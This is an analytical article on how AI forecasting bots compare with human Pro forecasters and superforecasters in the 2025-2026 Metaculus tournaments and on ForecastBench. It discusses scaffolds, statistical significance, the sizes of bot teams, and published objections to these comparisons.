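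That fall's Metaculus Cup, formerly the Quarterly Cup, gives a rough comparison between a bot and ordinary users. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metac Bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 23rd of 539. This put it in the top 5%, but many participants answered only a few questions. Among the 42 who answered more than three-quarters of them, 23rd place was slightly below the middle.

In the bot tournament, scaffolds (the design around a model) had begun to matter more. The best plain Metac Bot fell to 14th of 134, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and a version that could run several searches in turn came 10th. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers, 29 of whom had won prizes, and found that 34 of the 39 were by then using a leading model. It attributed the change to the spread of these models, since a better model no longer set a bot apart.

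The five best bots with scaffolds beat the plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus estimated that new models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold would be worth roughly nine months of progress. This probably overstates what a typical scaffold can add, because Metaculus chose these five bots after seeing the results, and the top bots in a large field usually owe part of their lead to luck.

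The survey is less reliable on which scaffold features helped. Prize winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others, and bots that drew on more research sources tended to score higher. Among the winners, bots also tended to score higher if they explicitly calculated base rates or limited how extreme a forecast could be. But developers who spend more on model calls may also test their bots more carefully. The pattern for base rates, at least, did not last. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* found almost no correlation between using base rates and a bot's score in the spring 2026 survey.

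## 2026: the bot team draws close to the Pro team

The Pros had lost most of their lead over the bot team by spring 2026, when they returned to Metaculus's bot tournament after a fall season with no published comparison. The bot team trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026, and 0.26 points that summer.

### The spring and summer results

The spring tournament ran from January 7 to April 15, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the ten Pros also answered. Metaculus published the results on September 2 in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). The bot team's score of -1.25 means it gave roughly 1% less probability than the Pro team to what actually happened. The summer tournament had 274 bots. On December 1, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros had won again, by an even smaller margin.

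The published *p*-values, 0.247 for spring and 0.935 for summer, come from different kinds of test. The spring test was one-sided, so its *p*-value is the probability that the Pros would lead by at least the observed margin if the teams were equally good. The summer test was two-sided, so it also counted leads of that size for the bots. A two-sided test makes more sense now that the bots could plausibly be ahead, and using one for spring doubles that *p*-value to about 0.49.

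| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots entered | 173 | 274 |
| Head-to-head score | -1.25 | -0.26 |
| 95% interval | -4.87 to 2.37 | about -6.6 to 6.1 (estimated from the *p*-value) |
| Two-sided *p*-value | about 0.49 | 0.935 |
| Pros ranked above every bot | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pros in the individual top ten | 9 | 6 |

If the seasons are independent, the improvement from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026 is too large to be explained by chance, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 28 points. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.784).

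Easier conditions for the bots are also a poor explanation for their improvement, since the Pros had more time for each question than in 2025. The spring set had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which bots had done worst, but this made little difference. With their scores for each question type from the second quarter of 2025, the bots would still have scored about -18.7 on the spring mix. They improved on all three types, to -2.5 on binary questions, -5.0 on multiple-choice and 3.5 on numeric, although Metaculus warns that these samples are small. There is no comparison for fall 2025, so it is unclear whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

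### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

As in late 2024, the lack of a significant result does not show that the teams were equal, because the spring data are also consistent with a Pro lead of almost five points or a bot lead of more than two.

The spring interval can be used to work out how many questions it would take to settle the matter. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average. Dividing by 1.98, the multiplier for a 95% interval with 99 questions, gives a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives the spread of the score from one question to the next, about 18 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points with a two-sided 5% test, Metaculus would need this many questions:

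(1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.15² / 2² ≈ 650

At about 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than two years, and the bots would change several times in that period. A single season like spring 2026 has only enough questions to reliably detect gaps of about 5 points or more.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, so it is weaker evidence of near parity. If summer also had about 100 shared questions, its *p*-value implies a spread of about 32 points per question. With that spread, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 2,000 questions. Weighting the two seasons by their precision gives a combined score of about -1, with an interval from -4.1 to 2.1.

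A gap of that size would matter little on a typical question. If the Pros gave 50% to what happened, a bot team trailing by 4 points would have given it 48%. The score varied by 40 to 50 points from question to question in 2025 but by only 18 in spring 2026, which suggests that the two teams had begun to make similar forecasts. The bot team could still have made a few serious mistakes that the average doesn't show.

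### Why the Pros won more questions but barely led

In spring, the Pro team outscored the bot team on 64% of the shared questions. If each team were equally likely to win any question, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The Pros' average lead was small because the bots often won by larger margins. For example, if the Pros won their questions by an average of 8 points, the bots must have won theirs by an average of nearly 11.

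One conjecture is that the Pros were often slightly more confident than the bots. If the Pros forecast 95% and the bots 90%, for example, the Pros would gain 5.4 points when the event happened and lose 69.3 when it didn't. They would win most such questions, but they would come out ahead only if the events happened more than about 93% of the time. A forecaster can therefore win most questions without being more accurate on average, so the average score is the better measure.

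### Why individual Pros outranked the bots

Metaculus also ranked individual Pros and bots on the shared questions. In spring, Pros took the first nine places. Two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, came next, just ahead of the tenth Pro. Yet the two teams had almost the same score, apparently because combining forecasts helped the bots more than it helped the Pros.

Subtracting one peer score from another gives an approximate head-to-head score, because in such a large field everyone is compared with almost the same average. GreeneiBot2, the top bot, averaged 20.5 peer points and scored -4.51 head-to-head against the Pro team, which puts the Pro team at about 25 and the bot team at about 24. The average Pro scored 22.6, so combining the Pros' forecasts added two or three points. Six members of the bot team made the individual top 20 and averaged 18, while the other four had lower totals,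 so combining the bots' forecasts added about six points. These figures are approximate because some bots missed questions.

The possible reasons for this difference are all conjecture. Because the Pros share their reasoning, each Pro's own forecast may already have included much of what the group knew. Many of the bots' errors come from a missed source or a bug that affects only one bot, and taking the median removes such errors on binary questions. Bots that rely on the same models probably also share some errors, which combining their forecasts would not remove.

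The ranking also favoured the Pros slightly. Metaculus ranks by total score, so a bot falls behind when it doesn't answer a question. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the Pros, but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The interval around that average, from 11 to 35, is too wide to tell whether the bot was really that good.

By summer, only four Pros ranked above every bot. Some of this change may be due to the larger field, because with 274 bots it is more likely that at least one has a lucky season. This affects the team comparison less, because Metaculus chooses the bot team based on other questions.

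### How many bots to combine

Metaculus tested bot teams of different sizes against the Pros, adding bots in order of their scores on the bot-only questions. In spring, teams of two to ten bots scored around -2, compared with -4.51 for the top bot alone. The team of four did best, but the differences among these small teams could be due to chance. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

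The same pattern appeared in summer, when Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored -12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the nine-bot team of 2024. When every bot counts equally, weak bots can outweigh the best ones, and the field includes many Metac Bots that run older or cheaper models for comparison. A small team of the season's best bots is therefore near parity with the Pros, but most bots are still well behind.

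### Better models and better scaffolds

In spring, Metaculus ran 65 Metac Bots, nearly all with the same simple prompt. The best used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a high reasoning setting, which lets the model work longer before answering. It averaged 11.3 points against the other Metac Bots, compared with 4.6 for the same model on its standard setting. Metaculus ran eight such pairs with different models, and the higher setting scored better in every pair. If the setting made no difference, that would happen by chance once in 256 attempts, though the pairs all answered the same questions and so were not fully independent.

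Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 on its high setting averaged 8.6 points, less than GPT-5.1. The best model of spring 2025, o3, averaged 8.5. The intervals overlap, so the order could easily be due to luck.

The clearer change was in scaffolds. A plain Metac Bot won the tournament in early 2025 and another came second that spring, but in spring 2026 the best one finished 18th and no other made the top 20. The winner, GreeneiBot2, searches the news, gets longer research reports from other AI tools, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to resolve a question so that a model can read them. It does this research in parallel, then combines several forecasts. Seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists.

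The scaffolds may not explain the whole difference, because bot makers could switch to a newer model during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. In the spring survey of bot makers, the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4. Of the 33 features Metaculus tested, use of GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with a bot's score (0.42), but none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

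### The forecast that bots would pass the Pros in 2027

In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* projected that bots would pass the Pros around June 2027. The bot team had nearly matched the Pro team in the spring tournament, which had closed a month earlier, but Metaculus had not yet published the result.

The projection came from the FutureEval model leaderboard, which tracks models continuously across most open Metaculus questions. The leaderboard sets GPT-4o's skill at zero and includes the Pros and the Community Prediction for comparison. In May, the best model was about 16 points behind the Pros, and Metaculus projected the date by extending the trend in a straight line. The date is very rough. At the rate of 0.9 points a month that Metaculus gives elsewhere, models would not close a 16-point gap until late 2027.

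The spring result does not refute this projection, because the leaderboard ranks single models with a simple prompt, while the bot team combines ten of the best bots, most of them with elaborate scaffolds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, tried to adjust for scaffolds by adding nine months of progress to the trend, which put the best bots at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. The scales differ, but this gap of about 5 points is close to the 4.5 points by which the top individual bot trailed the Pro team in spring.

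The Pros may also improve as AI does. *AI forecasting in 2026* says the Pros use language models too, and it cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The tournament therefore compares bots with skilled people who may have AI help, and cannot show how well the Pros would do without that help.

### Other comparisons with top forecasters

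In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the questions on ForecastBench, the Institute's own benchmark, come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. A bot called cassi, presumably from the same company, entered Metaculus's spring tournament and finished below all ten Pros on the shared questions.

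A week later, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The Superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. And the AI systems might simply be copying market prices, since the Institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

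The Institute had already acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), an outside analyst, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices and found that 442 were significantly less accurate, so most entries would have done better by copying the price exactly. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was demonstrably better than the market.

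Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argued that it was fair to test these two separately because others had already singled them out, and both beat the market on those tests. A bot that only copied the market could not beat it, so copying is unlikely to explain all of Cassi's result. The superforecasters had also seen market prices. However, their market score is based on 57 questions from a single round, and the AI systems answered different questions.

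Bots also compete against people in the Metaculus Cup. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. A plain Metac Bot came 33rd of 1,130, but it was in the lower half of the 54 participants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, and one called laertes was first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, cautions that such contests are more like exhibition matches than rigorous comparisons. Each Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck strongly affects the final rankings.

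In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited ForecastBench and the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The Pro comparison is consistent with "equal" but does not support "beat", since the Pro team has scored higher in all six published seasons.

### Which objections apply to the Pro comparison

Metaculus's comparison avoids Good Judgment's main objections to ForecastBench, because the Pros make new forecasts each season, on the same questions as the bots, and can discuss them as a team. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date. It also noted that the Pros had been winning "by a large margin", which was true of the results published by then.

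The comparison only partly avoids the problem of copying. Bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, but both can look up betting odds or market prices when a similar question exists elsewhere. If both teams rely on the same market, their forecasts will be similar regardless of skill.

Other objections apply in full. Good Judgment wants questions that come from real decision-makers and forecasts that people update over time. Metaculus's staff write or select the tournament questions, and they score only the forecasts standing at the close, so a team gets no credit for spotting a change early. The questions are also short-term, as Good Judgment pointed out. The answers to all the spring tournament's questions would be known by the end of May 2026.
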